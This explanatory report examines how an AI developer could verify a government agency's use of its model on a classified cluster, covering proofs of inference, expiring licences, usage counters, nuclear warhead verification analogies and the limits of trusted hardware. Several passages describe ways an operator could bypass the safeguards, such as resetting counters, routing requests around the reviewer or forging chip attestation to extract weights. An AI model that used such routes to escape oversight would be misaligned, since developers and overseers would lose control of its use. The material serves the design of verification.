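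Until recently, cryptographic proofs of inference took too much computation to be practical. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on less compute-intensive ways of checking inference, collects the overheads of earlier proof systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with the earlier system zkLLM, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measures a small model on ordinary processors without graphics chips. Sable and FlashProve, both from November 2026, are far faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

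| Source of the figure | Model | Time to produce the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *DiFR*, citing a 2025 system | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, on zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 104 seconds for a 16-token context |
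| Solberg, on Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Help Net Security, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 1 second for 110 tokens |

The tests used different hardware and different amounts of text, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Proving is still much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as the model takes to compute them. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load Anthropic tested.

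If the reviewer read 1,000 tokens for each of the invented agency's requests, it would read about a billion tokens a month. At FlashProve's speed, four graphics chips running continuously could prove all of that. The 2025 system, at 2,646 seconds per token, would have taken about 88,000 years to prove the same tokens on one machine. By default, according to Solberg, each FlashProve proof checks only one output token, which is enough for a reviewer's one-word verdict.

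The size of the proofs is a bigger obstacle. Each FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes, so a million proofs a month would send about 19 terabytes out of a network that would otherwise release less than a kilobyte. The agency could check the proofs inside the network, but the developer would then have to trust the agency's report of the result, which the proofs were meant to make unnecessary. Sable's proofs are larger still. Solberg hopes to shrink them by proving that a verifier accepted them, but that part is unfinished.

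The agency would also have to run the reviewer in a form the proof system supports. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles texts of at most 1,024 tokens, requires a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, and does not cover random sampling. FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic, while models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies slightly between machines. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's preferred output at every position, so an agency that ran its reviewer in the ordinary way could not count on proving the results later. The whole-number version is also a slightly different model, and in Sable's tests it preferred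 the same token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to remove this restriction by proving replies from unmodified commercial software. Song is an independent researcher, and the result needs outside confirmation. FlashProve itself is a research prototype. Anthropic does not maintain it or promise that its paper, formally checked protocol and running code agree.

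*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a check that takes much less computation. The computer commits to all the intermediate values of a computation in a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a random sample of them for checking. These values come from the model's processing of the prompt, so they could disclose something about a classified request. An inspector on the classified network could use this method, but a developer outside it probably could not.

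Proofs of which model produced an output may become routine before proofs of how the model was used. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods. To work for the agency's log, current systems would need to hide different information. FlashProve hides the model's weights from a customer who already has the prompt and the reply. On the cluster, the developer knows the weights, and the agency has to hide the prompts and replies from the developer while proving that they match the salted entries used to compute the root.

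## Licences that expire and counters that meter use

A developer could instead meter the model, which provides much less information than a log. The customer gets a licence for a set number of requests or a set period, and protected hardware stops the model when the licence runs out. This is called offline licensing because the hardware can check a licence without contacting anyone.

### How an offline licence works

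The licence is a short file that the developer signs. For the invented deployment, it could contain the hash of the model, the identity of the chips that may run it, a serial number, a quantity of 6,291,456 requests and an end date six months away. The process would go like this:

1. Somebody carries the file to the cluster. No data have to come back out, so the agency could also use a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction.
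2. The protected hardware checks the signature against the developer's public key, and checks that the licence matches the model and the chip.
3. It compares the serial number with that of the last licence it accepted and rejects any number that isn't higher. Without this check, the agency could load the same licence twice and get 12,582,912 requests.
4. It adds the licensed quantity to the allowance.
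5. It advances a counter by one before the model answers each request. If it did so afterwards, an administrator could cut the power between the answer and the count, and get the answer free.
6. When the counter reaches the allowance or the end date passes, it refuses further requests until it receives a licence with a higher serial number.

The counter must keep its value through a restart and never go backwards. If the server kept the count in an ordinary file, an administrator could copy the disk, use up the allowance, then restore the copy to reset the count. Some devices already prevent a similar rollback of firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. They compare the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and will not run an older version (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

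A usage counter would write far more often to memory that keeps its contents without power, which wears out with repeated writes. The hardware could reduce the writes by reserving requests in blocks. With blocks of 1,024, it would write only 6,144 times during the licence, and the agency would lose at most 1,024 requests in a sudden restart.

An end date also requires a clock that the agency can't change. A connected machine can get the time from a trusted server, but an air-gapped machine has only its own clock, which an administrator can normally set back. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a secure real-time clock in the protected hardware, or counting the chip's processing cycles instead. A cycle counter measures running time, so an operator could leave the chip idle and use the remaining time later. A licence for six months of continuous running would last a year on a cluster that ran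 half the time. Petrie and Aarne say that usage reports might reduce this problem.

### From export controls to customer licences

Researchers first proposed these licences as a way for governments to control AI chips after they were sold abroad. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) take the term "operating license" from a January 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They note that Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a similar mechanism, which they called offline licensing, the same month. In May 2024, Petrie published a firmware-based design for enforcing export controls.

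In the original setting, a government would decide whether a foreign buyer's chips could keep running, whereas here a private company would decide whether its own government could keep using a model. The licence could also be narrower than a chip licence, which can stop every program on the chip. If the developer put the licence check in the encrypted model's approved image, the agency could still use its servers for other work after the licence expired.

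Petrie and colleagues explain that expiry works better than a remote "off" command because a chip's owner controls which messages reach it and can block the command, but can't forge a renewal. Withholding a renewal therefore eventually stops the chip. Of the two methods, only expiry could work on an air-gapped network without the agency's help.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out the most developed version of this idea, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), in a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. They want it to let rival countries verify each other's use of AI chips without revealing their models or data. Each chip, or small group of chips, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor.

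The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything the chip communicates with, so it could read the data and instructions going in and out. It could encrypt those data, sign statements about the chip's work and, if its owners or regulators wanted, block work that broke a rule. It could also check the chip's results by recalculating a random part of them. Its design would be open source so that countries could inspect it for hidden surveillance functions.

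The signed statements are called receipts. A receipt for inference could record which model processed which data and what the output was. Other guarantee processors could combine detailed receipts into one that reveals less. For example, if three chips perform X, Y and Z operations, the combined receipt can show that the total was below some limit without revealing any chip's count.

Counting operations is harder when chips exchange results. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added that total to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. The guarantee processors would avoid this by keeping a separate figure for each chip and sending the whole list with the data. A large language model usually runs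 on several chips at once, so a meter that measured computation would need a similar method.

Receipts could also help show what a data center has not done. In a method Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, the operator produces receipts for all the work its chips did, and the verifier checks that the work and the idle time add up to the chips' total capacity.

Suppose the invented cluster has one server with eight AI chips, which provide 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If receipts show 3,600 chip-hours for the licensed model, 1,400 for other declared work and 750 idle, then 10 are missing. At the model's usual rate, that is enough for about 2,900 requests. But if the accounting were accurate only to within 1 percent, about 58 chip-hours could go missing unnoticed, enough for nearly 17,000 requests.

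### Receipts for safeguards against military use

Petrie and colleagues suggest that receipts could show that particular safeguards, such as those against military use, were in place while a model was running. This could help a developer that bans all military use and wants evidence that a civilian customer kept the relevant filter on.

A military customer is harder to check because most of its military uses are allowed. A receipt could show that the agreed classifier had processed every request, but not that it had flagged the forbidden ones.

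Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that misuse often depends on what someone does with the model's output, which the chip can't detect. If a model finds a weakness in a computer system, for example, the chip can't determine whether the user intends to repair it or exploit it. They suggest using sources outside the chip, such as inspections and whistleblowers, to help distinguish military uses from civilian ones.

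### What exists

FlexHEG remained largely a plan in 2025. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call it "a proposed technology". The technical study mentions one prototype, which measures a chip's power consumption in fine detail. These readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware and may help identify the type of work a chip is doing, but they don't reveal what a user asked the model.

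Some components are more mature. Many Intel processors contain a separate management processor that Intel uses for features such as anti-theft protection and licensing extra capabilities. Petrie and Aarne also think developers could turn existing network cards into guarantee processors, because data sent between servers already passes through them.

Petrie and Aarne propose a program costing $10 million to $100 million to build a complete system. Its four projects would develop an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of the chips' operations, and software to check that record against rules. If the result fitted easily into existing servers, deployment might take two to four years. If chip designers had to build it in, Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

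In a wider review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly found that many verification technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and that states could probably get around those on or near the chips until researchers made substantial progress.

A developer could count the hypothetical agency's requests without using all of FlexHEG by combining an encrypted model with a small protected counter, perhaps in the same hardware security module that holds the decryption key. This would be much simpler than recording every operation on a chip, but the developer would still depend on protected hardware in the agency's possession.

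### One total or 4,320

If the counter sends the developer a signed total only when the licence ends, the developer learns one number, such as 6,291,456, which fits in 23 bits. If the counter reported every hour instead, the developer would receive 4,320 numbers, averaging about 1,456 requests each. At 12 bits each, they would take up about 6.5 kilobytes.

The hourly numbers would reveal far more, because they would show when shifts begin, whether the office works at weekends and which nights are unusually busy. If use doubled for the twelve hours before an operation, it would add about 17,476 requests. The table shows how visible that increase would be at each reporting interval.

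| Reporting interval | Reports in six months | Average count | Effect of the twelve-hour surge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 1 | 6,291,456 | Up 0.28 percent |
| One month | 6 | 1,048,576 | Up 1.7 percent |
| One day | 180 | 34,953 | Up 50 percent, if all on one day |
| One hour | 4,320 | 1,456 | Up 100 percent for twelve hours |

Normal changes in workload would probably hide a surge in use before an operation in a monthly or six-month total, but anyone could see the surge in hourly reports. A classification officer might well treat hourly counts as secret even though they contain no text. Delaying the reports would remove the warning to an enemy, but the pattern could still reveal how the agency had prepared.

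More frequent reports would not show the developer whether the surge was allowed. Replacing a permitted request with a forbidden one leaves the count unchanged in every row of the table. Forbidden use could affect the total only by adding requests, and to notice the extra requests the developer would need to know how many permitted ones to expect. If 1,000 of a month's requests were forbidden, they would make up less than 0.1 percent of the total. If the agency always used its full allowance, the six-month total would be 6,291,456 whatever the requests contained.

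### What a count can support

A quantity cap limits the scale of any use, including a forbidden one. At one request per person, the agency could summarize the messages of about a million people a month. Covering about 340 million Americans would take 27 years, even if the agency did nothing else with the model. But watching 10,000 people would use less than 1 percent of one month's allowance.

The cap's effect also depends on what the hardware counts. An analyst can put one person's messages in a request or, if they fit, the messages of 50 people, so a developer concerned about scale should count tokens rather than requests. Neither count would cover a program that the model writes once and the agency then runs elsewhere.

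Expiry limits how long the agency can keep using an old version. A licence can specify the minimum software version it covers, so the agency has to install an improved safeguard before it can renew. Petrie and Aarne point out that operators can ignore an update until their licence runs out, but that frequent renewals are a burden. If the developer fixed a faulty classifier just after issuing a six-month licence, the old one could screen more than six million requests before the agency had to replace it. Monthly renewals would reduce that to about one million.

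Counters can also help detect unlicensed copies. A licence that names a chip won't unlock the model on another chip. A physical counter would also count requests sent to a throwaway copy of the server, which leave no gap in the original log. If the counter advances by 1,049,576 in a month while the tamper-evident log records 1,048,576 requests, 1,000 requests are missing from the log. The developer wouldn't know what they contained, but could raise the discrepancy with an inspector. This works only if the copy uses the same counter and the agency can't alter it.

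### The risk of a shutdown

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has made the most serious objection to such limits. In March 2026 he said he had reviewed AI contracts that contained dozens of restrictions and covered commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. If an operator violated the terms, he said, the model could theoretically "just stop in the middle of an operation" (*AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, Reuters, carried by iTnews). Michael did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems when he did the review.

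Michael was talking about contracts, and Anthropic's account of its technology suggests that the company could not have stopped Claude on those systems. An expiring licence would give a developer the power to stop its model.

A use counter is especially awkward because it runs down fastest when the agency is busiest. If a crisis began with 10 percent of the allowance left, enough for 18 days at the normal rate, a fivefold rise in use would exhaust it in less than four days. A broken clock or a damaged licence file could also stop the model, even if the developer and the agency agreed that it should keep running.

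Some military uses would leave no time to replace an expired licence. In WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), the officer, Michael, describes a hypothetical attack in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which is not enough time to bring a new licence into a classified building.

The objection is weaker when the agency can predict when it will reach the limit. Administrators could track the count and the expiry date and order a renewal months in advance, as they do with other supplies. But renewal would still require the developer's signature, and a developer could refuse to sign in order to influence a particular operation. Anthropic has said that it never tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner", but the Pentagon would have to rely on the company's future managers to behave the same way.

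### Keeping the model running

A grace period would let the model keep working after the licence expired. Thirty days would be enough to deal with a delayed courier or a damaged file, but not to replace the model. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon expected to need about seven. A six-month grace period would double the length of the hypothetical licence. If the developer found evidence of a violation and refused to renew, the agency could send another six million requests before the model stopped.

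Renewing early would have a similar effect. The developer could issue a new six-month licence every three months, so that the agency always had at least three months left. Petrie and colleagues likewise suggest that countries renew temporary commitments before they expire, so that if one intends to withdraw, the others get some warning. The developer could no longer act quickly, but the agency would never face a sudden stop.

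The hardware could also provide reduced service after expiry. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke, but warn that the level is hard to choose. Setting it too high would make the limit mean little, while setting it too low would make the guarantee almost worthless to the user. A tenth of the normal rate, about 146 requests an hour, might be enough for an office summarizing documents but not for missile defense. The developer could not fix a security flaw in the permanent minimum version without the agency's cooperation.

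The counter could keep running past the limit and sign a report of the excess instead of shutting the model down, which would remove the operational risk. The FlexHEG proposal treats this kind of verification without enforcement as a major alternative to automatic rules. The developer would give up the power to stop the model and would depend on the agency to release the report. But it would lose little ability to prevent forbidden surveillance, because the count measures how much the model is used and not what it is used for. The larger loss would be the power to refuse a renewal after learning of a violation from another source.

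Even reporting could cause political trouble. Michael's concerns about future supply grew after an AI executive asked whether the company's software had played a part in a successful military operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defense leaders realizing how indispensable Anthropic was and seeing the risk of losing access. An agreement to report usage totals on a fixed schedule, with no power to shut down the model, might cause less alarm than questions after a particular raid.

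The developer could instead share the power to renew licences with a third party, such as the agency's inspector general. FlexHEG's update system can require signatures from any k of n named parties, and licence renewals could work the same way. The table shows what would happen under different rules.

| Signatures needed to renew | If the developer refuses | If the third party refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
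| Developer | The licence expires | No effect |
| Developer or third party | The third party can renew | The developer can renew |
| Developer and third party | The licence expires | The licence expires |
| Any two of developer, agency and third party | The agency and third party can renew | The developer and agency can renew |

The last rule suits this dispute best. It would prevent the agency from renewing the licence alone and the developer from stopping an operation alone. If the developer refused to renew, the third party would decide. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that verification systems that can also enforce rules require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The developer would have to persuade the third party that a violation had occurred, and the third party would need access to classified evidence to judge the claim.

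The choice of third party would probably be contentious. In NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*, Michael compares AI models to aircraft and argues that a supplier has no say in where the military flies a plane it has bought. The same argument would apply to a private company that held the deciding signature. The Pentagon would be more likely to accept a government official with a clearance, but the developer would again have to take the official's verdict on trust.

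## How nuclear inspectors check secret objects without seeing them

Arms control has a long history of letting outsiders check classified objects. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues write in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* that the field has struggled for more than five decades to prove claims about nuclear weapons without revealing information about them. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, inspectors will want to know whether the sealed containers they are shown hold warheads. But warhead designs are secret, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons forbids nuclear states to help other countries build a bomb.

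### Information barriers

An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. The automated reviewer that sends a developer only an alert's category works on the same principle.

The instrument needs something to compare its measurements with. Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe two methods in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. In the attribute method, the two sides agree on unclassified properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the instrument reports whether the object has them. In the template method, the instrument compares the object's detailed radiation fingerprint with that of a reference object the inspectors already accept as genuine. Attributes are easier to fake because the host (the country that owns the warheads) knows the thresholds and can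 work out which substitutions would pass.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on an attribute system meant to let the two countries place plutonium and highly enriched uranium from their weapons programs under permanent IAEA monitoring while the material was still in classified forms. Shea, who headed the IAEA office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered verifying that each item was a warhead or a warhead component. This raised much greater security concerns and would have required trustworthy reference warheads, so they chose the easier goal of checking the material without establishing that it came from a warhead.

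The instrument had to answer three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material?
3. Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. A gamma-ray spectrometer and a neutron counter took the measurements inside shielded enclosures that blocked electromagnetic signals. The computers had no hard drives and held classified data only in memory that lost its contents without power. Operators could control the system only through simple switches. If anyone broke into the system during a classified measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cut the power, which erased the data.

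The system also had an open mode, in which inspectors could see the raw data from unclassified samples. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode the system was in, so no one could program it to measure correctly in open mode and give false results in secure mode.

American experts built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and the builders spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested letting the host read error codes privately, through a barrier that would assure inspectors the host was not tampering. Inspectors also had to calibrate the instrument with unclassified samples that might be quite unlike the plutonium they wanted to check.

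The project's final report said the working group had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. The 2001 paper was less confident, calling trust in the system's operation one of the greatest challenges. Shea blames the project's end mainly on a lack of support from the Bush and Putin administrations. When he wrote his account, Russia and the United States had still not concluded a verification agreement based on the project.

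### The UK-Norway Initiative

In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began designing an information barrier together, the first such collaboration between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They built two prototypes that showed a green light if a container held the declared radioactive material and a red light if it did not.

They tested the prototypes in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, and British experts played the inspectors. To avoid revealing weapons information, the mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Both prototypes worked, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). But the same report says that the host supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area, and that the exercise did not include authenticating it.

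The team later adapted the instrument to plutonium and tested it in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They wrote the software in two programming languages, one much closer to machine code, to find out whether either version was easier to authenticate. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes the instrument as a research tool. The instrument could recognize weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the team had not yet worked out how to interpret a green light from an unknown object at a working weapons site.

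Another exercise, held in Britain in 2010, tested access to buildings. The host refused to share design plans or discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not identify routes for removing material, judge the seals or rule out interference with the detector. They left without a full understanding of the facility. A developer's cleared staff could have the same difficulty when they read flagged prompts at the invented agency.

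### Certification and authentication

Before an inspection, the host has to certify that the instrument will not reveal secrets, and the inspector has to authenticate it by confirming that this particular unit works as designed and displays real measurements. These requirements conflict because each side wants to examine the instrument after the other has finished with it. If inspectors bring the instrument, the host will want time alone with it to look for hidden transmitters, and could alter it during that time. If the inspectors then take it away to check for alterations, the host will want to examine it again. Whoever handles it last has the advantage, and this is usually the host because the instrument stays at the host's site.

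The same conflict arises when an agency runs a developer's encrypted model. The agency wants to certify that the software leaks nothing, and the developer wants to authenticate that the agency is running it unaltered.

Joint design reduces the problem because both sides know what every component is for. They still have to check that the unit they use matches the design, which they can do by random selection. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units. The inspectors choose one to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspectors have a 90 percent chance of taking it home, where they can discover the alteration. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspectors will take home nine rigged units. The British and Norwegian team built its instrument from replaceable modules for a similar reason. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to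 swap any module, then examine the one removed. Even after a measurement, they could be allowed to check every module except the data processor.

Seals show whether anyone has opened an instrument or container since the inspectors last checked it, but they cannot reveal earlier alterations. Langner and colleagues also proposed a simulator that feeds artificial detector signals into the electronics, so inspectors can test the instrument without relying on samples the host controls.

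### A zero-knowledge inspection

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret measurement at all. Their 2014 *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, adapts zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography to physical objects. The inspector fires neutrons through a warhead at detectors behind it. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could rig.

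In this example, the inspectors know that each detector would show 1,000 bubbles if nothing blocked the neutrons. A warhead blocks some of the neutrons, and the number that get through at each position would reveal its design. The host therefore exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, giving each one exactly as many bubbles as a genuine warhead will prevent from forming. Opaque covers hide this preload from the inspectors.

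| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preload | 400 | 650 | 200 |
| Added through a genuine warhead | 600 | 350 | 800 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added through a fake | 600 | 500 | 800 |
| Total for a fake | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

Every genuine warhead gives totals of about 1,000, which the inspectors knew before they started, so they learn nothing about its design. Real counts vary randomly by about 32 (the square root of 1,000). The preload varies in the same way, and the sum of the two has the same random distribution as a count with no object present, so the inspectors learn nothing from the noise either. The fake's excess of 150 at detector B is almost five times the normal variation.

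A dishonest host could preload a set of detectors to suit the fake, with 400, 500 and 200 bubbles. To prevent this, the inspectors also measure a reference warhead that they already trust. The host brings two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspectors choose at the last minute which set to use with which object. If the host has prepared one set for the fake and one for the reference, the inspectors have a 50 percent chance of swapping them. Detector B would then show 1,150 behind the fake and 850 behind the reference. The host's chance of escaping detection in five rounds is

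(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3 percent.

The calculation assumes that the inspectors always notice a mismatch. A host that cheats also risks its own secrets, because totals other than 1,000 reveal something about the preload.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* describes a computer simulation in which lead replaced the tungsten in a test object. With 60 to 65 detectors, fewer than 1 percent of the fakes passed. At that level of strictness, the test also rejected 5 percent of genuine objects, and inspectors would have to measure every rejected object again.

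### The 2016 demonstration and later work

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used patterns of aluminum and steel cubes in place of warheads and put seven detectors behind the cubes. The expected total over ten exposures was 1,191 bubbles per detector.

The matching pattern produced totals consistent with random variation. The researchers then tried four altered patterns. Reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced differences far too large to be due to chance. Replacing one steel cube with aluminum was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a result at least as unusual as the one from this swap about 1.3 percent of the time, so inspectors would probably need to repeat the test.

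Philippe and colleagues also calculated a cheating host's chances when inspectors test ten objects together. The host's best strategy is to present nine fakes alongside the one reference object, with nine preloads made for fakes. The inspectors have a 10 percent chance of giving the reference object the one preload that suits it. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the calculation assumes they miss 10 percent of the time. The host's chance of escaping is therefore

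0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent.

Repeating the inspection would reduce it. The experiment supports the physics of the method, but it used one neutron energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) listed unresolved questions, including how to obtain and confirm a reference warhead, keep custody of the preloaded detectors, and use neutron beams safely on real weapons.

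The most serious of these problems is confirming that the reference warhead is real. Experts at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, reviewed the protocol at a meeting in 2014. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that without a trusted reference, all the objects could match each other and still be empty containers. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to put a fake there. An inspector might still suspect that the host had installed a fake for the inspection.

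The Sandia panel also worried about honest mistakes. If the object is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges could appear in the results. If the neutron source fails to turn on, the inspectors see the entire preload and can work out the secret measurement. Small errors could leak information gradually over many inspections. Marleau and colleagues still thought the inspector's last-minute choice was valuable whatever detector the two sides used.

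At the neutron energy used in the 2016 experiment, uranium-235 and the much less useful uranium-238 undergo fission at similar rates, so a host might try to substitute one for the other. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a test of a method that can tell isotopes apart. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulates another, which uses slower neutrons but still compares each object with one that inspectors have already authenticated.

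### Applying the methods to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on the nuclear case because AI inspectors would also have to protect sensitive information, deal with well-resourced adversaries and check both governments and companies. According to the paper, states will probably be less willing to accept costly verification for AI, since they currently treat AI security as a fairly low priority. A developer has less bargaining power with the agency than a treaty partner would, because it has no arsenal to open for inspection in return.

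The nuclear methods apply best to the claim that the agreed model is running. The weights are fixed, and the developer made the reference copy itself, so it doesn't face the inspectors' problem of finding a trustworthy reference warhead. A hash also has no random variation. These points also apply to the safeguard software.

Permitted use of an AI model has no reference item to compare against, because two lawful requests can have nothing in common and a lawful request to summarize someone's messages can match a forbidden one word for word.

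The developer and the agency could follow the Trilateral Initiative and check agreed attributes instead. For example, an information barrier could report once a month whether any account had sent more than 100 requests containing American phone numbers. But the agency would know the threshold, so an office could stop at 99 requests per account or replace the phone numbers with code names. An analyst can easily reword a prompt, but faking the plutonium attributes is much harder because a container needs real plutonium to pass. More broadly, Baker and colleagues say that even if inspectors can confirm that someone obeyed a technical rule in an AI agreement, they need a separate analysis to show that the rule achieves its purpose.

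False alarms are also harder to resolve. At the error rates assumed for the automated reviewer, about 1,049 permitted requests would trigger alerts each month, so a light that turned red at the first alert would always be red. Nuclear inspectors can check a suspicious result by measuring the object again, because the random variation in neutron counts is independent each time, but running the same prompt through the same classifier will usually repeat the mistake.

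The Sandia panel's idea of letting inspectors supply an object that should fail would work better for AI than for warheads. A failed warhead test can reveal the preload, but the developer could write forbidden test prompts that contained nothing classified. If the agency mixed 100 of them into its normal requests, the reviewer should flag about 90 at the assumed detection rate. A much lower number would suggest that the reviewer was not working properly. But if the agency's administrators could recognize the test prompts, they could send those to the reviewer and let other requests bypass it. It would be difficult to keep them from recognizing the prompts on a cluster they control.

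Arms control also offers a way to deal with missing evidence. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. The developer's contract could treat a missing log root or usage report the same way, so the developer would not have to prove what the prompts contained.

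## When the government owns the machines

A contract can make a missing report a violation, but it can't prevent the agency from sending false reports. The agency's ability to send them depends on how much of the evidence comes from equipment it controls, and on the hypothetical cluster, all of the evidence does.

| What the agency controls | What depends on it | What the agency could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
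| Processors and graphics chips | The signature on every measurement | Examine or replace a chip without telling the developer |
| Firmware | Correct measurements and isolated memory | Keep an old version with a known flaw |
| Key service | Release of the model only to the approved image | Change the release policy |
| Clock | Licence expiry and the age of revocation data | Set it back |
| Network | The path from users to the log, and from the log to the developer | Send requests elsewhere, or hold back a report |
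| Power | When a server restarts and has to attest again | Cut it at a chosen moment, or never restart |
| The building | Everything above | Open a server, or refuse entry to an inspector |

The agency can use the network and the power supply to withhold or delay evidence, but the developer will notice the gap. With a chip's signing key, the agency could sign false measurements that pass every check, and the key service would then release the model's decryption key to a machine with no protections. The agency could then decrypt the weights and run them without the safeguard, the log or the counter. If anyone found out, the manufacturer could revoke the chip's certificate, but the agency would still have the weights.

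### What the chip makers promise

Chip makers designed TEEs mainly for customers who rent computers from a cloud company. In a 2021 presentation, AMD described SEV-SNP, its TEE technology, as protection against a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs a server's virtual machines). Among physical attacks, AMD listed protection only against "offline" ones, which do not target a running machine.

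University researchers showed in 2025 that physical access can undermine attestation on current server chips, and *TEE.fail* (2025) showed it again that October. Intel acknowledged the problem in a statement on encrypted memory, but said such attacks fall outside what its memory encryption protects against and declined to give the first one an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

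NVIDIA promises somewhat more. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that confidential mode covers. It excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks. It also excludes denial of service, because an operator can always disconnect a virtual machine's network or power. But data in the server's main memory rely on Intel's or AMD's protection, so the server as a whole is no safer than its processor. SecurityWeek reported that the October research also affected NVIDIA's confidential mode.

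Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the owner physically protects the machine. Owners can help by identifying the certificates of the machines they control. This helps a bank that trusts a cloud company to guard its machines, but it would only show the developer that the machine is held by the customer it wants to check.

Some official guidance overstates how well hardware enclaves resist physical tampering. RAND's guide to confidential computing repeats a company's claim that they are "tamper-proof against physical access". Intel's and AMD's statements about their own products contradict this claim and are better evidence.

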